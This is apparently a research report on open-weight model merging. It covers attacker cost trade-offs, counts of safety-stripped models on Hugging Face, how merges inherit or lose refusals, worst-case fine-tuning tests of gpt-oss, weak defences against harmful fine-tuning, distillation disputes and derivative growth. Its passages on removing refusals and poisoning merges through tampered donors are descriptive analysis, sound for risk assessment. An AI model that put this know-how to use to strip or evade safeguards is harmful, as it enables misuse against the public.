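| Two models whose skills can work one after the other | Run both | Nothing |
| Two models with expensive skills that the task needs together | Train one skill into the other model | Nearly all of F |

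Only the last row resembles the $300,000 case, and it makes p smaller, because the attacker needs two donors that also share a base. If each donor exists with a probability of 30% and they share a base half the time, and if these chances are independent, then

p = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045

or slightly under 5%.

Data on published repositories fit the objection. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, counts 12,360 repositories on the Hub built to remove safeguards, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies and 178 datasets. Only 547, or 4.4%, were merges.

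The firm also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend these models. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. One family of ready-made models, Dolphin, appeared in 30% of all the applications, mainly because a popular program for running models at home offers it by default. In the hacking tools, the harmful behaviour came from the instructions and software that developers put around a model, without altering its weights further.

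An AI classifier sorted all of these repositories, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgement. More importantly, the counts miss merges that people keep on their own computers, and a competent criminal has little reason to upload one. The counts are good evidence that hobbyists and low-skill developers use models without changing them, but they don't cover what well-funded groups do in private.

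### How common are safety-modified derivatives?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the most thorough count of downloads. Sokhansanj searched the Hub for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, about 0.4% of the two million models on the Hub. The repositories had a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Repositories from five accounts received 61% of the 43.1 million downloads.

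The total is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. His search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models whose safeguards have not been removed, and nearly a tenth of the repositories had no download figures. One person may also download the same model many times.

Later counts differ in what they include. 10a Labs' total of 12,360 repositories is higher, but it includes merges and datasets. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the Hub listed more than 6,000 models modified with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. In late 2025 a developer released a tool that automates the work, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, according to 10a Labs. A specialist interviewed by Michigan Public said that a $400 laptop is now enough.

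These models comply with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified ones. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, at least in part, with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. In a trial by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reported in the Combating Terrorism Center article, the two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests. Ordinary models often did not fully refuse either, as full refusals made up just 57% of the nearly 2,500 responses from all 27 models in that trial.

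For an attacker who wants a small model that doesn't refuse, then, p is close to 1 and S is close to zero. The modified models cluster around eight billion weights, a size that runs on home computers. But compliance is different from ability. In Sokhansanj's tests, some models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as models with 70 billion, which doesn't show that they were as capable. The test requests also included disinformation and bias, which call for little expertise. The large supply of compliant models is therefore weak evidence that donors with rare harmful skills exist.

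### Does a merge inherit missing safeguards?

Refusal training changes a model's weights, as any other training does, so merging can dilute that change or pass it on. In *Model merging and safety alignment: one bad model spoils the bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that the methods spread misalignment along with expertise. The researchers proposed generating safety examples to help merged models keep their safeguards.

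More recent results suggest that merging itself is less harmful than that subtitle implies. In a control experiment for *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), researchers merged every pair from five specialised models, ten merges in all. The merged models still refused nearly every plainly harmful request. All five donors had also refused such requests, so none of the merges included an unsafe model.

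Merging a model that has safeguards with one that lacks them weakens the safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging a chat model with the base model it came from, for one Gemma and one Qwen model. As the base's share grew, the merged models did worse on a test of toxic language, until they scored about the same as the base. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Wang, Gu and colleagues' merge of five donors also scored far below the best donor at refusing harmful requests.

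*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also argues that such blends create no new risk, because the plain base is already public and any blend is at least as safe as the base. This mostly holds for knowledge but is too strong as a general claim. Plain bases are poor at following instructions, so a blend that follows them well and rarely refuses could be more useful to an attacker than either of the models it was made from. The argument also doesn't extend to merges with other people's donor models, which can add skills the base never had.

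Merging can spread good behaviour too. *Mix Data or Merge Models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of merging with three ways of mixing training data for making one model helpful, honest and harmless. The paper's own merging method did 2% to 5% better than mixing the data. An attacker who merges a safety-modified donor with an ordinary model may therefore get some of the refusals back, and has to test for that. Honest users worry instead about losing safeguards. Song and Zheng describe merging medical expertise into a model without weakening its safeguards as an open problem.

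### What worst-case tests cost and found

The best evidence on F comes from developers who have attacked their own models. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger version, with about 120 billion weights, to be as dangerous as they could make it. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. That is the assumed attacker's budget, not what OpenAI spent on the tests. With F at $1 million and the other figures as in the expensive case, a search for donors would save about $49,000 on average.

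The first stage removed the model's refusals. Refusal rates on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.

The researchers then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one in-house test and did worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing requests and to web browsing.

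Cybersecurity training achieved less. Training on 264 problems from hacking competitions raised the model's score on professional-level problems by less than the margin of error. The model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of drawing out its abilities added at most four percentage points. The failures were mostly general, such as bad time management and clumsy use of tools, and more security training would not obviously fix them.

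According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after this fine-tuning. "High" is the level at which OpenAI expects a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

In biology, much of the improvement came with the cheap change, while in cybersecurity the expensive training added almost nothing. An attacker gains little by avoiding a large training cost (F in the cost formula) if the training would hardly have helped. Donor models with serious harmful skills should also be scarce, since someone would have to pay for the training and then give the model away.

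The tests may understate what an attacker could do, since Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that lacked the same fine-tuning, so those models' worst cases could be worse than they appeared.

Open models have also advanced. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.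 For that task, an attacker had no refusal to remove, so F was already zero.

That test used the model as Moonshot served it. According to the article, nobody outside the company knows how K3 would behave after someone tried to remove its safeguards, and no other major developer of open models has answered the question either. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is at least a partial exception.

Tse and colleagues want worst-case fine-tuning to be required before any frontier open release, and they list merging among the changes that developers should test. Merging is hard to test before release because no public donors built on the new model exist yet, so a developer can only train stand-ins and guess what others will publish later. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-authored the framework, released GLM-5.3 more slowly, letting vetted security partners examine the model first and publishing the weights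 after the safety evaluations were complete.

### Can developers make harmful training more expensive?

If developers could raise F, fewer attackers could afford harmful training, though donors would become more valuable to attackers who found them. Defences against harmful fine-tuning have so far raised F only temporarily. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models and continued the harmful training for longer than the usual tests do. Harmfulness increased in all 72 defended runs. In one setting with a Llama 3.1 model, every defended version ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker chooses how long to train, so a defence that holds for a short run may add only a few hours of GPU time to F.

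Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining may work better, because an attacker then has to teach the model the knowledge instead of uncovering it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models pretrained on filtered text resisted harmful fine-tuning far more strongly than models patched afterwards. However, OpenAI roughly halved the biology data in several of gpt-oss's training sets, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes an outside test of open models trained on biological data, which showed that harmful knowledge could survive filtering and be recovered with common techniques.

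These findings may be compatible, because halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous material, and a model of biological sequences learns differently from one trained on text. Filtering probably raises F for some kinds of knowledge, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### The cost of trusting a stranger's donor

The $1,000 search cost in the expensive case may be too low. An attacker has only a description page to go on, and its writer may have exaggerated, tested the model badly or lied. Removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities, as the Combating Terrorism Center article points out, so a donor that answers every question may answer many of them wrongly.

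Tampering makes vetting even harder. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that a doctored donor can pass safety checks on its own and still make a merge unsafe. This most obviously puts honest users who check their donors one by one at risk, but it also means that attackers can't rely on tests of the separate donors to predict how the merge will behave either.

Checking whether a donor model has a harmful skill takes expertise as well as computing. An amateur can see at once whether a model refuses, but can't easily tell a correct technical answer from a wrong one that sounds confident. So the attackers who gain most from a donor, because they could never train one themselves, are also the least able to recognise a good one.

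In the expensive case, S could be $1,000, the cost of vetting twenty candidates at $50 each, and searching first would save $14,000 on average. If the attacker has to pay an expert $1,000 to examine each candidate, S rises to $20,000 and searching first loses about $5,000 on average.

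## How do capabilities spread through public donor models?

### From Claude to a home computer

Anthropic sells access to its model Claude but keeps the weights private, so nobody outside the company can merge Claude with another model. People can still train an open model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, and publish the result as a donor.

In February 2026, a developer known as Jackrong fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open Alibaba model with 27 billion weights, on examples of Claude 4.6 Opus working through problems step by step. Featherless' *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* (2026), a hosting company's page for the model, lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter and republish it. Jackrong thanks two other developers for publishing distilled datasets, according to Hugging Face's *qwen3.5 27b Claude 4.6*, a page for one of the copies. In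 April, Jackrong also released the training code with a guide for beginners.

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Quantizing it to four bits per weight reduces that to 13.5 gigabytes. The quantized copy became the most downloaded version on Hugging Face.

| Version | Recorded downloads |
|---|---|
| Jackrong's fine-tune | 87,400 |
| Quantized copy | 167,000 |
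| Quantized copy of a second version | 39,200 |
| Quantized copy of a safety-modified version | 24,400 |

Another user, leobobo, fine-tuned the second version further. All these models share a base, so anyone could add Jackrong's task vector to a different fine-tune of Qwen3.5-27B, quantize the merge and publish it for others to merge. R1's reasoning had already spread this way, through a merge, from DeepSeek to TNG's Chimera and then to the users of a hosting platform.

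When Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, a developer repeated Jackrong's recipe on it with about 14,000 examples from Claude. Developers rarely transfer weights between different base models, but they can train any model on the same text. Distillation can therefore bring a skill into a new model family, and copying and merging can then spread it within that family.

It is less clear how much of Claude's ability these models picked up. The Hugging Face page for a quantized copy, *Qwen3.6-27B — Claude Opus Reasoning Distilled · GGUF*, describes the main improvement as tidier reasoning with fewer repetitive loops. It says that the fine-tune preserved the base model's coding and mathematics abilities, but does not say that it improved them. Users may be getting Qwen's ability with Claude's way of working.

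### One parent or several

A fine-tuned model has one parent. If one developer fine-tunes a base model for mathematics and another fine-tunes the same base for Cantonese, neither model gains the other's skill. To get both skills by fine-tuning, someone has to train one of the models again on the skill it lacks. A merged model has several parents, so it can combine the two models.

Biologists use the same contrast to explain an advantage of sexual reproduction, known as the Fisher–Muller effect. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can't be combined in one descendant, so the lines carrying them compete and one dies out. Sexual reproduction can combine the mutations, so the population adapts faster.

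Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the mathematics of such populations to AI models. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills. Each item has a frequency pᵢ, the chance that a random output shows it. A new model learns from n outputs of its parent and copies the frequencies it finds there. Diversity is the chance that two random outputs show different items:

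H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If each generation learns only from the last, expected diversity after t generations is

E[Hₜ] = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 200 outputs per generation, about two fifths of the diversity disappears within a hundred generations, and rare items tend to go first. Adding m real examples to each generation stops the decline. As long as m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about

H* × 2m/(2m + 1)

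where H* is the diversity of the real data. Ten real examples per generation preserve 95% of it, however many synthetic ones there are. Keeping one particular rare skill takes far more. A skill that appears in one real example out of ten thousand has only a 63% chance of appearing at all in a batch of ten thousand.

These losses come from retraining on outputs, so they affect distillation but not downloading. A downloaded file is an exact copy, so an old donor model remains available unchanged for as long as somebody hosts it.

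With N parents, the chance that at least one of them holds a rare item is

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

where q is the chance that any one parent holds it and ρ measures how alike the parents are. If q is 20%, five unrelated parents have a 67% chance between them. If ρ is 0.5, as it might be for donors trained on similar data, the chance falls to 44%.

Averaging the outputs of N parents makes a rare item N times as likely to be present in the child but only 1/N as strong, so its expected share stays the same. Taking each item from the parent that holds it most strongly avoids this dilution, but requires a reliable test to identify that parent. Gilestro notes that the result applies to averaging weights only by analogy, since a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights.

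### Testing the comparison on real models

Gilestro also trained adapters for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and merged all three. On easy versions of the tasks, with a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base, the merge got 87% right overall and the best single adapter got 81%. On hard versions both got 41%, while a system that kept the adapters separate and sent each question to the right one got 50%. The best single adapter is a weak comparison for the merge, because each adapter was trained on only a third of the material.

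A longer experiment followed three lines of models through six generations. Each line learned the same six skills, one per generation from a public dataset, but in a different order. The lines also had different rules for merging.

| Rule | Accuracy on all six skills after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 79% |
| Merge in the first two generations, then stop | 79% |
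| Merge with one's own ancestor from three generations back | 66% |
| Merge with another line every generation | 27% |

Selective merging led early, 68% to 60%, but the lead later disappeared. This was expected because every line was scheduled to learn every skill. Developers on the Hub follow no such schedule, and a line may never gain a skill except through a merge, so the experiment probably understates what merging can add on the Hub.

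The collapse to 27% shows a risk of repeated merging. Its timing depended on either the age of the adapters or the number of skills in them, but the experiment couldn't separate the two. Gilestro first suspected that the collapse came from combining skills with clashing answer formats, such as "yes/no" and "1/2" for a choice between two options, but delaying the clash by four generations didn't delay the collapse.

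Clashing formats damaged individual merges. Among 39 pairs of adapters, those whose answers to the same questions differed more tended to merge worse (rank correlation 0.45), while the distance between their weights did not predict how well they merged. Someone choosing donors could therefore learn more by comparing their answers than by comparing their weights.

Longer training did not harm merges in these tests. Merges of two adapters with unrelated skills improved from 76% to 95% as training went from one pass through the data to twelve. Horoi and colleagues found that longer training made merges worse, but they merged seven or eight donors at once, which makes interference more likely. Gilestro's language models all had seven billion weights or fewer, and most experiments used only three training runs. The tests also used tasks where a program could mark every answer right or wrong, while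 the Hub has no such check for most skills.

### How image input spread

All the skills in Gilestro's language models fitted into adapters of the same shape. Image input is harder to add by merging, because a model usually needs an extra network to process images, and a text model has no matching weights to average with that network's.

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, traced how the ability to work with images and text spread. Cebrian used Laufer and colleagues' July 2025 snapshot of the Hub, which records 3.02 million links from parent to child models, and counted how often the child of a text model was labelled as having this ability.

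| Type of link from a text model | Links | Children that handle images | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 22,928 | 50 | 0.22% (0.17% to 0.29%) |
| Merge | 11,594 | 12 | 0.10% (0.06% to 0.18%) |
| Quantization | 10,487 | 14 | 0.13% (0.08% to 0.22%) |
| Adapter | 97 | 1 | Too few to estimate |

Merges gained the ability about half as often as fine-tunes. If the links were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But one developer can upload many similar models, so the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

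Quantization adds no skill, so the 14 cases in the quantization row are probably labelling errors. They suggest a background error rate of about 0.13%. The rate for merges is no higher, so there is no clear sign that merging brought image input into text lines. A merge of a text model with an image-capable one should have counted among the 12, provided its developer recorded both parents.

Fine-tunes of image-capable models usually kept image input. About 66% of them also carried the image label, and 94.5% of image-capable fine-tunes came from image-capable parents. Cebrian calls this a founder effect, a term from biology for the way a population that grows from a few early arrivals inherits their traits. Google's Gemma family had its first image-capable version about one month after its first text model, while the GLM family took about 26 months.

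Three founder models accounted for 49% of the fine-tuning links between image-capable models. Donut, a document-reading model from the Korean company Naver, accounted for 28%, so the 49% figure doesn't describe chat models alone.

About 60% of the image-capable models had no recorded parent, and Cebrian treats these as new founders. That is doubtful, because many may be derivatives whose developers left the parent field blank. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for working out a model's ancestry from its weights, cites a measurement that more than 60% of all models on the Hub have no documented parent.

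Skill in mathematics or Cantonese should pass through merges more easily than the ability to take image input, because it uses weights that every model in a family already has. Cebrian's data can't be used to test this, since the Hub's task labels don't record such skills.

### The complaints about distillation

Jackrong's model is a small example of a practice that Anthropic says Chinese companies carry out on an industrial scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it complained to US senators that Alibaba had collected nearly 29 million more through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

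By September the company was accusing seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives exchange counts for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
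| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recorded conversations from resellers, and MiniMax secretly set up its own resale service. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate training method but objects to covert copying through fraudulent accounts. It also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copies.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry called this "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry replied that distillation was a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on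 Chinese AI firms*).

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic. They say Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models.

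Most of these replies concern whether distillation is wrong and whether Anthropic is in a position to complain, and they barely address whether the exchanges took place. Anthropic has the detailed evidence on that question, but the counts come from its own records and it competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory lends its account some support.

Nobody has shown how much the copying improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's wider AI industry. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

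The dispute matters for merging because several of the accused companies publish their weights. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, Claude's abilities reached Jackrong's model by two routes, the Qwen base and Jackrong's own training data. The 151 million exchanges began too late to explain the Qwen route, because they started in May and Jackrong had already published a fine-tune of Qwen3.5-27B in February.

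### Who gains

People who could never have trained a model themselves gain most from public fine-tuned models. Without them, small teams would often have had a worse model or none. The CantoneseLLM team got instruction-following from Alibaba's training, and Lin and colleagues moved Turkish skills to a newer Llama without training on Turkish again.

Somebody still has to train the first donor for a neglected language, and models derived from it may then lose that language. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives drift from supporting many languages towards supporting only English. They measured this from the models' descriptions, so some developers may merely have stopped listing languages that still work. But a developer who fine-tunes for English coding has little reason to check whether the model still handles Malagasy, and Gilestro's theory predicts that models learning from each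 other's outputs lose rare skills first. Merging in a Malagasy donor could restore the skill, though an equal blend of many donors would dilute it.

A company can use every public donor and add private ones, so it always has at least as many to choose from as an outsider, but the larger pool may improve its best merge only slightly. In the earlier example, eight public donors for each of two skills gave 64 pairs. A company with eight more donors for each skill would have 256. If the pairs' scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 256 would beat the best of 64 by about half a standard deviation on average. If the standard deviation is two points, that is a gain of about one point, and the company has to test four times as many merges to get it.

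The number of donor models therefore matters less than it seems to. The company's stronger advantage is control, as Cohere's merges showed. If a donor is missing, the company can train one from the right checkpoint, whereas an outsider needs somebody else to have published a model with that skill. The company can also build private tests that distinguish good merges from bad ones.

Developers of popular base models also gain, because other people keep paying to train new donors for their models. Closed laboratories get nothing back from unauthorised distillation. In terms of the earlier formula for when a producer trains a model, these laboratories pay F, and their competitors and the public share part of E.

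### Faults spread too

A merge can combine its donors' faults as well as their skills. An equal blend dilutes the donors' changes but not the base model, so a fault in the base reaches every merge at full strength unless the donors' training corrected it. Adding donors weakens a fault that only one of them has, but it also raises the chance that at least one donor is faulty. If 5% of donors have a hidden fault, that chance is 26% for a merge of six.

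Some experimental evidence suggests that fine-tuned models inherit traits from their base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites work on adversarial prompts, which are inputs tuned to make a model misbehave. Prompts tuned on a base model worked better against its fine-tunes than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

Counts from the Hub suggest that recorded inheritance of vulnerabilities is fairly rare. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. Of these, 3,765 named a parent, but only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of the faults in these 3,765 models therefore either arose in the derivative or went unnoticed in the parent. There were also 136 flagged models with fine-tuned children, 419 in total, or about three each. These figures cover fine-tuning but not merges, and they miss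 every model whose developer didn't name its parent.

Missing records also make faults hard to remove. When Marcoroni-7B-v3 disappeared from the Hub, its descendants stayed, and users who wanted to avoid them had to rely on their developers' descriptions. *modelDNA* partly addresses this problem with a tool that can estimate how much of each donor went into a merge. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples.

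## How quickly do modifications accumulate around a popular base model?

Alibaba's Qwen has more published derivatives than any other family of open models. In March 2026, Hugging Face put the number at more than 113,000. By August it was 151,448, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Google's models came second with 82,506. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about the autumn report.

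Hugging Face also reported that users added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, the total would have reached between 170,900 and 174,100 after the 108 days between the summer and autumn reports, which agrees with the November figure. The March figure fits less well, because growing from 113,000 to 151,448 in the 150 days between the March and summer reports would take 256 new derivatives a day. The March report may have used data from January or early February, or Hugging Face may have changed its counting rule.

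The growth is fast but roughly steady. At 195 a day, the August total would take a little over two years to double.

### Other ways of counting

Alibaba's own figure is much higher. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports the company's statement that its 460 or so open Qwen models had led to more than 300,000 derivatives. The article gives no counting method, but a broader definition of a derivative and the inclusion of other sites could explain the gap. In March, Hugging Face's total rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The same ratio would raise August's 151,448 to about 268,000. Developers also publish on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, describes the 151,448 as the number "on Hugging Face alone".

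Even the lower figure includes many files that are useless as donors. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of models on the Hub grew by 21.5%. The number labelled GGUF, a format for running quantized models on home computers, grew by 464%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the summer report. Conversions therefore probably make up a growing share of the daily additions.

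*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts a derivative only if its page names one of about 1,500 tracked language models as its base and it has more than five downloads. It excludes GGUF copies and conversions to MLX, a format for Apple computers. The report gives shares instead of totals. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

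Qwen's share in February may have been higher than normal because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe its usual share since May 2025 as 40% or more and growing slowly.

The 69% is also a share of a fairly small group, because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators, classifiers and every model with no recorded parent. The whole Hub gained about 2,500 models a day in early 2026, and Qwen's 180 to 210 were only about 8% of them.

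### One family, many bases

When developers concentrate on one base, more of their models can be merged with each other. If N derivatives are divided among several bases, and sᵢ is the share built on base i, the number of pairs with a common base is roughly

(N²/2) Σ sᵢ²

If five base models each have an equal share of the derivatives, the squared shares sum to 0.2. If one base has 69% of the derivatives, the sum is at least 0.48, so the same number of derivatives gives more than twice as many compatible pairs.

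But Qwen's derivatives start from many different checkpoints. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. If the 151,448 derivatives were spread evenly over all 460 Qwen models, each model would have about 330 derivatives. There would then be about 25 million compatible pairs, compared with 11.5 billion if every derivative had the same base.

The real split is less even, so more pairs are compatible. Six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other major developers combined. Fine-tuned models probably cluster around the same few sizes.

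Offering a model family in many sizes divides its pool of derivatives, but it also helps the pool grow. theCUBE Research, another analyst firm, argues that a family with many sizes lets developers move from a small local model to a large hosted one without switching families. DeepSeek's most popular models, by contrast, are very large. In January 2026 they handled 31.1% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. But the following month, DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers except Alibaba together accounted for only about 1% of new derivatives.

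The family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced in 2025 give a direct estimate of how divided the Hub is. They recorded 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. Of the 18.3 billion possible pairs of these children, 119.8 million were siblings, meaning fine-tuned models with the same parent. Two fine-tuned models chosen at random therefore had about a 0.7% chance of being siblings, the same as if developers had spread their work evenly over about 150 parents.

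These numbers also imply that no parent could have had more than about 15,500 recorded fine-tuned children, because a parent with n children has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of siblings. This limit covers models of every kind, and the model with the most derivatives, counting all types of derivative, was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev.

Models can also be compatible when their pages name different parents. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in formats convenient for running or fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name that copy as the parent, but the resulting model may still merge well with one fine-tuned from Alibaba's original.

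### How a family grows

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest family trees from the dates when developers created each model. The curves were S-shaped: slow at first, then steep, then flatter. The simplest equation for such a curve is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of models so far, r is the early growth rate and K is the number at which growth stops. At first, each new model brings more people to the family. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of K, and it slows as fewer developers remain who want to adapt that family.

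Qwen's steady rate is compatible with S-shaped growth for each version if Alibaba keeps releasing new ones. If it releases a version every six months and each eventually attracts the same number of derivatives, the total rate stays roughly constant, because growth speeds up for new versions as it slows down for old ones. At 195 derivatives a day, each version would attract about 35,000 across all its sizes.

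A less popular base model gets far fewer derivatives. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146, spread over five generations. Only 18 of them, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes, so most of the family carries the changes that two early developers made.

Long chains of changes are fairly rare across the Hub. Of the 191,072 fine-tuned models, about one in five had a recorded grandparent and one in seventeen a great-grandparent. Developers mostly go back to the original model and make separate changes to it. Merging can combine these changes, but Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

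The separate changes may also overlap a good deal. Laufer and colleagues compared models' tags and other labels and found that siblings' labels resembled each other more than they resembled the parent's, which suggests that developers tend to change models in similar ways. However, models with similar labels can have quite different weights.

Early derivative counts for a single release are hard to find, but Lambert and Brand publish early download figures, which show how soon developers obtain a new model. The table gives average daily downloads for the four-billion-weight Qwen3.5 and for DeepSeek OCR, a three-billion-weight model for reading documents.

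| Time since release | Qwen3.5 4B | DeepSeek OCR |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Second week | 84,000 | 143,000 |
| Days 15 to 30 | 103,000 | 188,000 |
| Days 31 to 60 | 130,000 | 170,000 |
| Days 61 to 90 | | 113,000 |
| Days 91 to 180 | | 96,000 |

Downloads of the Qwen model were still speeding up in the second month. DeepSeek OCR's had begun to slow by then, but it still had nearly 100,000 downloads a day several months later. Automatic systems that fetch the same file repeatedly inflate both columns, particularly for small models like these.

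Public attention fades sooner. Hugging Face estimates that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, collected over 13,000 likes in its first month, about 70% of the nearly 19,000 it had after just under three months.

### More combinations than anyone can test

The number of possible merges grows much faster than the number of donors. With n compatible donors, there are

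n(n − 1)/2 pairs

2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more

and each group can be blended in many different proportions. The last column of the table assumes $2 a test, or about an hour's GPU rental.

| Donors | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Cost of testing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 4,083 | $132 |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 10³⁰ | $9,900 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | About 10³⁰¹ | $999,000 |

For eight-billion-weight models, a laptop could do the arithmetic for all 499,500 pairs in less than three days, at half a second each, but reading and writing the files would take about six months. Testing each merge on 1,000 questions would take about 85 years on one gaming card, at the hour and a half per merge that Mencattini and colleagues' card needed for a somewhat smaller model. A thousand such cards could do it in a month. Testing therefore limits how fast people can find good merges, and the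 backlog grows with each new donor. The thousand-and-first donor would add a thousand pairs, which would cost $2,000 to test.

A complete search would also find many merges that scored well only by luck. If all 499,500 merges were equally good, luck could put the best score nearly seven points too high, compared with about 3.6 points for the best of 100 by the same calculation. The leading merges would therefore need a second test on new questions.

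Developers can avoid testing every pair by first testing the 1,000 donors one at a time, which costs $2,000, and then testing all 45 pairs of the best ten, which costs another $90. This shortcut can miss donors that are weak overall but have one useful strength, like one of the donors in Maiti and colleagues' tool-use merge. People try only a tiny fraction of the possible merges. The 38,000 merged language models that Lu and colleagues reported on the Hub amount to about one for every 3,000 sibling pairs in the 2025 family trees.

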